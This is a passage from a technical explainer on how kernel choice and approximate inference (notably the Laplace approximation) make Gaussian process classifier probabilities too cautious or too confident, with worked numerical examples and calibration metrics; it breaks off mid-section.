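# Calibration of Gaussian process classifiers: how kernels and approximate inference make predicted probabilities too cautious or too confident

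## What does a Gaussian process classifier compute, and when are its probabilities calibrated?

A Gaussian process classifier learns from labelled examples and predicts the probability that a new input belongs to one of two classes. Logistic regression does this with a fixed formula and a few coefficients, whereas a Gaussian process classifier starts with a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. Williams and Barber (1998) gave an early treatment in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, cite applications ranging from prostate cancer prediction to the prognosis of cracks in welds. In such applications, the probability matters as well as the predicted class, because a 55% chance of a tumour and a 95% chance call for different decisions. But the predicted probabilities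 can be closer to 0.5, or closer to 0 and 1, than the evidence supports, and more than one part of the method can cause either error.

### The model

Write x for an input and y for its label, which is +1 or −1. The model supposes a latent function f, an unseen function that can take any real value, and a link function that turns f(x) into a probability. With the probit link, Φ, which is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

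p(y = 1 | x) = Φ(f(x)).

Φ maps a latent value f of 0 to a probability of 0.5, 1 to 0.84 and 2 to 0.98, and negative values mirror these below 0.5. Bortolussi's lecture slides, *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes*, reproduce pages of a 2006 textbook in which Rasmussen and Williams call f a nuisance function. It is never observed and makes the model convenient to write down, but the goal of the computation is to average it out. Williams and Barber used the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−f)) in place of Φ. The logistic is flatter at the origin (slope 0.25 against 0.40) and approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, so a latent value of 2 gives a probability of only 0.88. Latent values under the two links are therefore not directly comparable.

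The prior on f is a Gaussian process, which means that the latent values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean is zero. As Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, point out, a zero mean gives every input a probability of 1/2 before any data arrive. Everything else in the prior comes from the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance of the latent values at two inputs. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

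k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

The amplitude σ_f is the prior standard deviation of the latent function, and it controls how extreme the probabilities can be under the prior, before the labels have any influence. At σ_f = 1, the prior on Φ(f(x)) is exactly uniform between 0 and 1. Smaller values concentrate the prior around 0.5, and larger values concentrate it near 0 and 1. Williams and Barber noted that their own scale parameter determines whether the probabilities stay near 0.5 or take extreme values. Nickisch and Rasmussen show that in the limit as σ_f shrinks to zero, the labels have no effect and the posterior equals the prior. As σ_f grows, the link acts more like a step function, and beyond some threshold further increases have no effect.

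The length-scale ℓ is the distance over which latent values stay strongly correlated. The prior correlation between two latent values is 0.61 when their inputs are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. A very short length-scale limits each training case's influence to inputs very close to its own, while a very long one makes the latent values nearly equal everywhere, so the model can represent little more than a constant.

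Given n labelled cases, the data D, Bayes' rule yields the posterior over the vector **f** of latent values at the training inputs:

p(**f** | D) = N(**f** | 0, K) ∏ Φ(yᵢ fᵢ) / p(D).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels with the latent function averaged out. (Practitioners usually choose σ_f and ℓ by maximising it.) A prediction at a test input x\* then takes two averages. Averaging over **f** gives a distribution for the latent value f\* at the test input, and averaging Φ(f\*) over that distribution gives the predictive probability:

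p(y\* = 1 | D) = ∫ Φ(f\*) p(f\* | D) df\*.

### Why the exact answer has no closed form

These steps are routine in regression with Gaussian noise, because a Gaussian prior multiplied by a Gaussian likelihood is again Gaussian. In classification, each label instead contributes an S-shaped factor, Φ(yᵢ fᵢ). Kuss and Rasmussen describe each factor as softly cutting away the half of the prior that disagrees with the label. The resulting posterior has a single peak but is lopsided, and no standard formula gives its mean, variance or normalising constant.

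Rewriting the probit link shows more exactly where the difficulty lies. Φ(f) is the probability that f plus a standard normal error is positive, so the model is equivalent to one that adds noise to the latent function and takes the sign of the result as the label. The marginal likelihood of n labels is then the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables, with covariance K + I, all have the signs given by the labels. Two such variables are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is their correlation. A similar formula covers three variables, but no general elementary formula exists for four or more, and n was 767 in one of Kuss and Rasmussen's experiments.

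The formula for two variables gives an exact prediction when there is only one training label. If that label is +1, the predictive probability of class +1 at x\* is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, with ρ = k(x, x\*)/(1 + σ_f²). With σ_f = 1, this probability is 2/3 at the training input, 0.60 one length-scale away and 0.52 two length-scales away. At three length-scales the label has practically no influence. With σ_f = 3, the same label would give 0.86 at the training input, which shows how much of the stated confidence can come from the prior.

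For realistic n, an approximation has to replace the exact computation. Tatzel, Wenger and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Non-Conjugate Gaussian Processes By Trading Off Computation For Uncertainty*, note that this holds for nonlinear links in general. They also warn that approximation error affects the model's reliability, but the stated uncertainty usually doesn't account for it. The main approximation methods are as follows.

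- The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and takes its width from the curvature there.
- Expectation propagation (EP) builds a Gaussian by repeatedly matching the mean and variance of each latent value.
- Variational inference picks, from a tractable family, the distribution that maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior itself; it is slow, but exact in the limit of long runs, and so serves as the reference for the others.

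### How latent variance pulls a probability towards 0.5

Laplace, EP and the Gaussian kind of variational inference all end with the same two objects, a mean vector **m** and a covariance matrix A for the latent values at the training inputs. The latent value at a test input is then Gaussian too, with mean and variance

μ\* = **k**\*ᵀ K⁻¹ **m**,

σ\*² = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**\*ᵀ (K⁻¹ − K⁻¹ A K⁻¹) **k**\*,

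where **k**\* lists the prior covariances between x\* and the training inputs. The variance has two sources. Even someone who knew the training latent values exactly would remain unsure of f\*, by the amount k(x\*, x\*) − **k**\*ᵀK⁻¹**k**\*. The remainder, **k**\*ᵀK⁻¹AK⁻¹**k**\*, is doubt about the training values themselves, carried over to the new input. Far from all data **k**\* vanishes, the latent mean returns to 0 and the latent variance to σ_f².

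With a probit link the last average now has a closed form. Adding the standard normal error to f\* gives a Gaussian with mean μ\* and variance 1 + σ\*², and the predictive probability is the chance that this sum is positive:

p(y\* = 1 | D) ≈ Φ(μ\* / √(1 + σ\*²)).

In the one-label example, the posterior at the training input has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Putting these into the formula gives 0.668, and the exact value is 0.667, so assuming a Gaussian shape adds almost no error in this example, provided that the mean and variance are right.

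The denominator makes predictions more cautious as the latent variance grows. With the latent mean fixed at μ\* = 1, the predictive probability is 0.84 with no latent variance, 0.69 with σ\*² = 3, and 0.58 with σ\*² = 24. This caution is appropriate because we are less certain about the latent function, even though our best guess about it is unchanged. Inserting μ\* directly into Φ would give 0.84 each time and ignore that uncertainty. Williams and Barber list the failure to average over it as a difference between older nonparametric methods and a Bayesian treatment.

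Latent variance can bring a probability arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never across it, because the sign of μ\* alone determines the more probable class. Counting misclassified cases therefore cannot detect this effect. The prediction depends only on the ratio μ\*/√(1 + σ\*²), so quite different latent distributions can give the same probability. For example, a mean of 1 with no variance, a mean of 2 with variance 3 and a mean of 5 with variance 24 all give 0.84. Nickisch and Rasmussen conclude that an approximation can get both the latent mean and variance wrong and still predict well.

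### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, write this condition as E[Y | p(X)] = p(X), where p(X) is the predicted probability of a class and Y is 1 if the case belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. In an example from Lane (2025), *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a classifier that gives ten cases a confidence of 0.7 each and is right on seven is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Calibration has to be checked over a group of cases, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

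Real outputs seldom repeat, so one sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence there, and a calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b counts the cases in bin b. *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes it as the average vertical gap between the reliability curve and the diagonal.

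Three other scores need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the label that occurred. Lower values are better for both. The information score is the average of log₂ p plus the log loss, in bits, of a baseline that uses the training set's class frequencies as its prediction for every input. Higher values are better. With two equally frequent classes, the score is 1 bit if the classifier assigns probability 1 to every correct label and 0 if it always assigns probability 1/2.

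Ten cases are enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose that the inputs separate them into two groups of five, that four of the five in group A belong to class 1, and that one of the five in group B does. Suppose also that the training set had equal numbers of both classes. Four forecasters give each group a single probability of class 1:

| Forecast for A / B | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Information score (bits) |
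|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why calibration alone is not enough to judge a classifier. Half of the ten cases belong to class 1, so a constant forecast of 0.5 matches the observed frequency exactly and has an ECE of zero, but it is useless because it does not separate group A from group B. The forecast of 0.65 and 0.35 is miscalibrated but clearly more useful. Meteorologists call the constant forecast climatology. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity and found that a climatological forecaster passed the standard calibration check as well as an ideal forecaster who knew the state of the atmosphere.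 They recommended maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is the spread of the predicted probabilities away from the overall class frequency. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution, as a decomposition that Lane reviews shows: score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the groups differ from the overall frequency, and is 0.3² = 0.09 for any forecast that separates A and B. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, 0.25 here. The forecast of 0.65 and 0.35 is too cautious, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to its score, but resolution still subtracts 0.09. The constant forecast has no calibration gap, but it also has no resolution to lower its score.

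A classifier can therefore output probabilities near 0.5 and still be well calibrated. Where the classes overlap so that inputs carry either label about equally often, 0.5 is the correct probability. The classifier would be miscalibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it gave a probability of 0.55 belonged to the class. A histogram of predicted probabilities cannot show this because it does not include the outcomes.

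In the middle rows of the table, one forecaster is too cautious by 0.15 and the other is too confident by 0.15, yet they have the same ECE and Brier score. Log loss differs between them because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the over-confident forecaster had predicted 0.99 and 0.01, its information score would have fallen to −0.34 bits, which is worse than ignoring the inputs, and at 1 and 0 its log loss would have been infinite. But a poor log loss also does not show whether a forecaster is too cautious or too confident.

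Dropping the absolute value from the ECE can show whether a classifier is over-confident or under-confident overall. However, bins with opposite errors then cancel, so a signed value near zero may mean either good calibration or large errors in both directions. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes this problem and recommends using the signed value alongside ECE. Berta and colleagues avoid the cancellation by splitting the calibration error into an over-confident part, from cases where the favoured class occurs less often than predicted, and an under-confident part, from cases where it occurs more often. The two parts add up to the total calibration error. For the forecast of 0.65 and 0.35, the over-confident part is 0 and the under-confident part is 0.15.

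Sampling noise can also make a calibrated forecast look miscalibrated. Ten cases with a true probability of 0.7 yield exactly seven successes in only 27% of samples, and the average gap between the observed frequency and 0.7 is 0.11. Because the ECE takes absolute values, such gaps add up instead of averaging out, and Berta and colleagues stress that the binned estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. They tested estimators on the outputs of 176 real binary classifiers, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that the true error was available. Most estimators that used the same cases to fit the calibration curve and to measure the gap were too high in 69 to 98% of the draws. This is a reason to be wary of small ECE differences on small test sets. Two of the six test sets in Nickisch and Rasmussen's comparison had 100 cases, so ten equally filled bins would hold only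 ten cases each.

### Too cautious compared with what?

The last section measured classifiers against observed frequencies. Much of the literature on Gaussian process classifiers instead measures them against the exact posterior of the same model, which in practice means a long MCMC run with the same kernel and parameters. When Kuss and Rasmussen call the predictions of the Laplace approximation "over-conservative", they mean that these are closer to 0.5 than the MCMC predictions are. Nickisch and Rasmussen judge under-confidence and over-confidence in the same way, whereas Berta and colleagues define both terms by the true frequencies.

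A Gaussian process classifier's exact predictive probabilities are calibrated if the true latent function is a draw from the prior, with the kernel parameters that the model uses, and the labels arise through the model's link function. Each prediction is then the conditional probability of the label given the data, so among all the cases where it equals 0.8, 80% belong to the class. This calibration is guaranteed only on average over the functions that the prior can produce, not for each function. Real data may not meet these conditions, and if the kernel, its parameters or the link do not suit the data, even the exact posterior can be badly calibrated.

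In a group of test cases where 80% belong to class 1, the exact posterior might give each case a class 1 probability of 0.9, and an approximation might give 0.8. The approximation is then over-cautious relative to the exact posterior but perfectly calibrated against the observed frequencies, so switching to MCMC would make the reliability diagram worse. If both give 0.6 instead, the approximation matches the exact posterior, but its probabilities are still over-cautious relative to the frequencies. Longer sampling would not help in that case, and any improvement has to come from changing the kernel or its parameters, or from correcting the finished probabilities.

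## Why can a single squared-exponential kernel leave probabilities near 0.5 even with exact inference?

Even with the exact posterior, predicted probabilities can lie close to 0.5 for most test inputs, because the kernel determines how strongly each label affects predictions and how far that effect reaches. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) proves that the exact posterior under a probit link is a skew-Gaussian process, which, unlike a Gaussian process, can be asymmetric. A squared-exponential kernel with one amplitude and one length-scale for all inputs remains a common choice. For example, *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (2026) uses it for every method in its comparison.

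### What one label can do

The exact prediction from a single positive label, introduced above, separates the two effects. The labels at the training input x and the test input x′ are the signs of two sums, each a latent value plus an independent standard normal error. The correlation of these sums is

r = k(x, x′) / √((1 + k(x, x))(1 + k(x′, x′))).

The arcsine in the prediction comes from the probability that both sums are positive. This is 1/4 at r = 0 and grows with r at a rate equal to the joint density of the standardised variables at the origin, 1/(2π√(1 − r²)), which integrates to arcsin(r)/(2π). Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces the result back to Stieltjes in 1889. Dividing by 1/2, the probability that the training label is positive, gives

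p(y′ = 1 | y = 1) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This formula holds for any kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation splits into two factors:

r = [σ_f² / (1 + σ_f²)] · exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²).

The amplitude sets the first factor, and the distance measured in length-scales sets the second. Because the two factors are multiplied, either one can bring r close to zero regardless of the other's value.

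| Distance from the label, in length-scales | σ_f = 1 | σ_f = 5 | σ_f → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.911 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.542 | 0.543 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.504 |

The top row gives the probability that a second label drawn at the same input would agree with the first, so choosing an amplitude amounts to assuming a level of label noise. If one label in five were flipped at random everywhere, two labels at the same input would agree 68% of the time, close to the 0.667 that σ_f = 1 implies. If one in twenty were flipped, they would agree 90.5% of the time, close to the value for σ_f = 5.

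The amplitude matters much less farther from the labelled input. Raising σ_f from 1 to 5 adds 0.24 to the predicted probability at the labelled input, 0.10 one length-scale away and 0.02 at two. Even an infinite amplitude can't raise the probability above 0.543 at two length-scales. Increasing the amplitude to correct overly cautious predictions will therefore change little if the test inputs are several length-scales from the data.

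### More labels, and inputs far from all of them

The exact prediction has the same structure with n labels. In *Scalable Computation of Predictive Probabilities in Probit Models with Gaussian Process Priors*, Cao, Durante and Genton (2020) write the predictive probability as a ratio. The numerator is the joint probability of the training labels and a positive label at the test input, and the denominator is the marginal likelihood of the training labels. If the test input is far from all the data, its label is practically independent of the others. The numerator is then half the denominator, so the prediction is 1/2 regardless of the number of training labels or their values.

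Positive labels near the test input reinforce one another. The probability that three variables are all positive is 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of their three pairwise correlations divided by 4π, which lets us calculate the prediction from two labels. With one positive label on each side of the test input, both one length-scale away, the prediction is 0.688 at σ_f = 1 and 0.866 at σ_f = 5, compared with 0.598 and 0.698 for a single label. If the two labels are each three length-scales away, the prediction is only 0.504 at σ_f = 1 and 0.507 at σ_f = 5.

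Collecting many labels at one input doesn't help much elsewhere. Suppose there were so many labels at x that its latent value was known to be exactly 2, which corresponds to a class probability of 0.98. With σ_f = 1, the predicted probability would be 0.83 one length-scale away, 0.58 at two and 0.51 at three. The remaining uncertainty is about how the function changes between x and the test input, and only labels nearer the test input can reduce it.

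Far from the data, a predictive probability of 0.5 can mean either that the true class probability is highly uncertain or that it is almost certainly close to 0.5. The latent value f has returned to its prior there, with standard deviation σ_f, so the class probability Φ(f) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(arcsin(σ_f²/(1 + σ_f²))/(2π)). This is 0.29 for σ_f = 1 and 0.45 for σ_f = 5. The second value is close to 0.5, the standard deviation of a variable that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With the larger amplitude, the distant label is probably quite predictable under the model, but there is no information about which class is more likely. With an amplitude close to zero, the label is almost certainly a coin toss under the model.

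Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, measured the return to 0.5 far from the training data, using synthetic data with two inputs and known class frequencies. They trained a classifier with a squared-exponential kernel on 250 to 10,000 cases, nearly all within a radius of a few tens of units. The fitted length-scales lay between 5.4 and 9.4. At test radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the classifier gave probabilities of about 0.5 with a high standard deviation, at every training size. Most of the neural networks in the study, which used piecewise linear activations, gave probabilities near 1 at these inputs, with a standard deviation near zero. The Gaussian process software used a Laplace approximation with a logistic link, but exact inference would also return to 0.5, because the covariance between these distant inputs and the training data vanishes.

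### The limits of amplitude and length-scale

A test input far from the training data can get a probability near 0.5, but the kernel's amplitude and length-scale can also keep probabilities near 0.5 across the whole input space, including among the training cases.

As σ_f shrinks to zero, so does every latent value, and every class probability becomes 1/2. The marginal likelihood of n labels is then 2⁻ⁿ, the same as for n fair coin tosses. As ℓ shrinks to zero with σ_f fixed, the kernel matrix K tends to σ_f² times the identity matrix, provided that no two training inputs coincide. The labels are again independent, each with prior probability 1/2, so the marginal likelihood is again 2⁻ⁿ. Nickisch and Rasmussen use this value as a baseline and regard inference as successful only if the marginal likelihood exceeds it. The baseline is 2⁻ⁿ because the marginal likelihoods of all 2ⁿ possible labellings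 sum to 1 and so average 2⁻ⁿ. A kernel has found some structure in the labels only if it gives the observed labelling a higher marginal likelihood than that average.

The two limits differ on the training set. A tiny amplitude gives a prediction of 0.5 everywhere, including at the training inputs. With a tiny length-scale, each training input is still influenced by its own label, so with σ_f = 5 the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.911 at every training input and 0.5 at any new one. Nickisch and Rasmussen call this overfitting. It makes a Gaussian process classifier too cautious on new cases, whereas one would expect overfitting to make most other classifiers too confident.

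A very long length-scale works in another way. Every entry of K tends to σ_f², which leaves the model with only one class probability for the entire input space. With σ_f = 1 the prior on that probability is uniform, and after s positive labels out of n the prediction everywhere is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Grefsrud and colleagues discuss this old estimator under the name Bayes–Laplace. One positive label gives 2/3, matching the table. Five positive labels out of ten give 0.5 and nine out of ten give 0.83, so a long length-scale leads to probabilities near 0.5 only if the classes are roughly balanced. With unbalanced classes, the probabilities cluster near the class frequency. In both cases, they carry no information about the individual input.

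With σ_f = 1, the marginal likelihood in this limit is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, where s is the number of positive labels. Nickisch and Rasmussen give 2⁻ⁿ here too, because their appendix puts the one eigenvalue of K that doesn't vanish into the factor for a single label, when it should enter the factors for all n. For two labels, the correct value is 1/3 if they agree and 1/6 if they differ, while coin tossing gives 1/4. For ten labels, coin tossing gives about 0.001, and the constant model gives 0.009 when nine are positive and 0.0004 when five are. The constant model therefore does better than coin tossing on lopsided labels and worse on balanced ones.

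Between these extremes, the amplitude and length-scale interact, and Nickisch and Rasmussen divide the possibilities into nine regimes. The amplitude is large in regimes 1 to 3, medium in 4 to 6 and small in 7 to 9, and within each group the length-scale goes from short to long. They illustrate the regimes by plotting each one's posterior for two training cases, a positive label at x = √2 and a negative one at x = −√2. With only two training cases, the three-variable formula also gives the exact predictions. The table lists the probability of a positive label at the positive training input and at a new input, x = 2√2, which is farther from the negative case.

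| Regime | σ_f | ℓ | Marginal likelihood | Probability at x = √2 | Probability at x = 2√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 1.0 | 0.247 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 2.7 | 0.156 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 12.2 | 0.061 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.249 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.203 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 1 | 12.2 | 0.169 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 2.7 | 0.246 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
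| 9 | 0.22 | 12.2 | 0.243 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only regime 2 gives a confident prediction at the new input. In regime 1 the model predicts the training case confidently, but the length-scale is too short for much of that confidence to extend to an input 1.4 units away. In regimes 7 to 9 the amplitude is so small that the length-scale has little effect.

Regimes 3 and 6 have the same long length-scale, yet the new input's predicted probability is 0.67 in regime 3 and 0.51 in regime 6. When ℓ is much longer than the distance between two inputs, the difference between their latent values has a prior standard deviation of about σ_f |x − x′|/ℓ. For the two training cases, this is 1.0 in regime 3 and 0.23 in regime 6. A larger amplitude can therefore at least partly offset a longer length-scale, because separating the classes depends on the ratio σ_f/ℓ, but it cannot offset a length-scale that is too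 short.

Every marginal likelihood in the table is below 1/4, the probability of the two labels under coin tossing, because this kernel makes nearby labels likely to agree and these two disagree. If both labels had been positive, the marginal likelihood in regime 3 would have been 0.44. Two cases are too few to choose between kernels. With real data, the choice of σ_f and ℓ depends on many labels.

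### One length-scale for many inputs

The squared distance in the kernel is a sum over input dimensions, so it tends to grow as dimensions are added. For points spread uniformly over a d-dimensional unit cube, *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) gives an average squared distance of d/6, with a spread that shrinks relative to the range of possible distances as d grows. With ℓ = 1, two points at the average squared distance have a prior correlation of 0.85 in 2 dimensions, 0.43 in 10 and 0.007 in 60. One positive label with σ_f = 1 then moves the other point's probability to 0.64, 0.57 and 0.501 respectively. In 60 dimensions, about 95% of pairs are between 2.6 and 3.6 length-scales apart, so few training points are close to any given test point. A length-scale that works well in two dimensions therefore leaves points isolated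 in 60.

Most of the experiments on this effect come from Bayesian optimisation, where a Gaussian process regression model guides the search for the best input to a function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, write the kernel without the 2 in the exponent and take inputs uniform over the cube. Two random inputs are then more than 6.58 length-scales apart with probability above 99% once d reaches 205 for a length-scale of 0.5, or 473 for a length-scale of 1. The correlation at that distance is about 10⁻¹⁹. In double precision, the derivative of the kernel with respect to the length-scale is then effectively zero, so a fit that starts from such a length-scale can't move away from it.

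On two synthetic functions with 500 training inputs, a squared-exponential model with an initial length-scale of 0.5 had a mean squared test error below 0.2 in 50 and 100 dimensions, but about 1.0 in 200 or more. With an initial length-scale of 1, the failure began at 400 dimensions. In regression, the prediction for a test input isolated from the training data is the prior mean, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5 in classification.

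Later work supports the diagnosis. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) finds that gradients vanish even in low dimensions when the initial length-scales are short, and that a prior favouring long length-scales prevents this. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) proposed a length-scale prior that scales with the number of dimensions in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, and *BO-Arena* (2026) calls the version that grows with √d arguably the simplest solution so far. None of this work involved class labels, but classification should be no easier, because the kernel matrix is the same for class labels and measured values, and a binary label usually carries less information than a measured value.

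Scaling the length-scale with √d keeps the correlations from vanishing, but it makes them nearly equal. *Numerically Stable Sparse Gaussian Processes via Minimum Separation using Cover Trees* (2022) shows that with ℓ = √d and independent inputs, every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix converges to the same constant as d grows. For the unit cube and σ_f = 1, that constant is e^(−1/12), or 0.92. *Further Understanding of a Local Gaussian Process Approximation* (2024) obtains a similar result for Gaussian inputs and shows that the probability of a given deviation from the constant falls at least as fast as 1/d.

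If all pairs of inputs were equally similar, the latent function would be the sum of a level shared by all inputs and an independent part for each input. The training labels would help the model estimate the shared level but not the independent part at a new input. Every test input would therefore get the same probability, about 0.5 if the classes were balanced.

This limit assumes a fixed number of training cases. In practice, the small remaining differences between kernel entries can contain a good deal of information. With ℓ = √d, the 8% of the prior variance that the points do not share comes almost entirely from linear trends across the inputs, and a model can estimate d slopes if it has many more than d cases. The model then behaves much like a linear classifier, which may explain why the √d rule works as well as it does. The model needs a larger amplitude to give confident predictions,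 because only a small part of the prior variance can separate the classes.

Irrelevant inputs make it even harder to choose a shared length-scale. Suppose that the class depends only on the first of six inputs, all ranging from 0 to 1, and that a length-scale of 0.3 suits the first. Two cases with the same first input still differ in the other five by an average squared distance of 5/6, which cuts their correlation to about 0.01. With σ_f = 1, a positive label on one case raises the predicted probability for the other from 0.5 to only 0.502.

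Raising the length-scale to 0.91 would bring the correlation back to 0.61. But the two ends of the first input's range would then have a correlation of 0.55 when the other inputs agree, so the prior would make similar latent values likely at both ends. With 50 irrelevant inputs, a correlation of 0.61 requires a length-scale of 2.9, which raises the correlation between the ends to 0.94. A shared length-scale must therefore either give cases that belong together a low correlation or give cases that differ in the first input a high one, which obscures the difference between the classes. A separate length-scale for each input avoids this particular conflict.

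### When 0.5 is the right answer

Probabilities near 0.5 are correct if the labels are that noisy. Grefsrud and colleagues generated two classes from identical distributions, so no classifier could do better than chance. As they added data, the fitted variance of the latent function quickly approached zero, as it should for such data, and the predicted probabilities stayed near 0.5.

Where data are missing, a probability of 0.5 can be a reasonable way to express ignorance and still be badly calibrated against the true frequencies there. In the main experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues, one class dominated in the outer tails of the data. The Gaussian process classifier gave tail probabilities closer to 0.5 than the true frequencies, and its calibration scores there were worse. Scores averaged over the whole test set barely reflected this because so few cases lay in the tails. Grefsrud and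 colleagues argue that a classifier can't both give unbiased estimates of the frequencies and always predict 0.5 where there are no data.

The formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) gives the size of this bias. If 80% of labels at some input are positive, the average prediction there is 0.60 after one label, 0.75 after ten and 0.79 after a hundred. Where the true frequency is 50% there is no bias, and where it is 20% the predictions are too high on average. If the true frequencies vary across inputs as the prior assumes, the predictions are calibrated over the whole collection, even though they are too cautious on average at the inputs with a frequency of 80%.

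The caution reflects a wrong prior when the true frequencies do not vary as the prior assumes. For example, a model with σ_f = 1 assigns probability 0.667 to a second label agreeing with the first at the same input. If the labels are almost free of noise, the two will agree nearly every time, so 0.667 is too cautious. The same probability is over-confident for pure coin tosses, which agree half the time. In both cases the exact posterior is correct given the prior.

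The kernel can also be too smooth. *Posterior contraction in Gaussian process regression using Wasserstein approximations* (2015) notes that functions drawn from a squared-exponential prior are infinitely smooth and therefore unsuited to modelling rougher ones. In classification, this matters at sharp class boundaries. With σ_f = 1, the slope of the latent function has a prior standard deviation of 1 per length-scale. At that slope, the latent value takes 3.3 length-scales to rise from −1.64 to 1.64, which raises the class probability from 0.05 to 0.95. If the real boundary is much narrower, the model will tend to give intermediate probabilities to cases on either side whose class is clear. A shorter length-scale would allow a steeper change, but each label would then inform predictions over a smaller region.

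More data can correct for a wrong prior if the labelled inputs are close enough together. With σ_f = 1, if all the labels at an input agree, the predicted probability there rises from 0.67 after one label to 0.92 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. In one or two dimensions, a few hundred training cases may put that many labels within a fraction of a length-scale of most test inputs. In 60 dimensions with a length-scale of 1, hardly any test input has even one label that close.

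## Why does the Laplace approximation make predictions too cautious?

The caution described so far comes from the model itself, so it would remain under exact inference. The Laplace approximation adds further caution, only a little when the kernel already keeps the exact posterior cautious but a great deal when the exact posterior would be confident. Williams and Barber used the approximation for Gaussian process classification with a logistic link. The calculations below use the probit link because the exact answers for one label are known with that link.

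### From the peak to a prediction

To find the posterior's peak, the method maximises the log posterior, which up to a constant is

Ψ(**f**) = Σ ln Φ(yᵢfᵢ) − ½ **f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**.

Both terms are concave, so there is only one peak, and Newton's method finds it. Each step fits a quadratic to Ψ at the current **f** and moves to the maximum of that quadratic:

**f** ← (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹ (W**f** + **g**).

Here **g** is the gradient of the log likelihood, with entries gᵢ = yᵢφ(fᵢ)/Φ(yᵢfᵢ), where φ is the standard normal density. W is a diagonal matrix with entries wᵢ = gᵢ(gᵢ + fᵢ), the curvature each label contributes. Kuss and Rasmussen shorten any step that fails to raise Ψ. Once the steps converge to **m**, the approximation is a Gaussian with mean **m** and covariance A = (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹.

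At the peak the gradient of Ψ is zero, so **m** = K**g**, and the general formulas for the latent mean and variance at a test input simplify to

μ\* = **k**\*ᵀ**g**,

σ\*² = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**\*ᵀ(K + W⁻¹)⁻¹**k**\*.

The variance has the same form as in Gaussian process regression, with each label acting as a measurement whose noise variance is 1/wᵢ. This noise variance depends strongly on where the peak lies. For a positive label, it is 1.6 if the latent value at the peak is 0, and 75 if the latent value is 3. A label therefore reduces the variance very little once the latent value at the peak strongly favors that label.

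With a single positive label and σ_f = 5, K is the number 25. Newton's method starts at 0 and moves to 1.18, 1.68, 1.84 and 1.85, where it converges. The curvature there is w = 0.143, which gives a variance of 1/(0.04 + 0.143) = 5.5. The predictive probability at the training input is then Φ(1.85/√6.5) = 0.767, but the exact value is 0.911.

### Why the peak is a poor centre

Kuss and Rasmussen illustrate the problem with this same prior and label. The label removes most of the prior's mass below zero, but because the prior is highest at zero, the exact posterior still peaks fairly close to it, at 1.85. Most of the posterior's mass lies further out, and its mean is 3.91. Laplace's Gaussian puts 21% of its mass below zero, compared with 6% for the exact posterior, and only 4% above a latent value of 6, compared with 23%.

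The mismatch depends on the amplitude:

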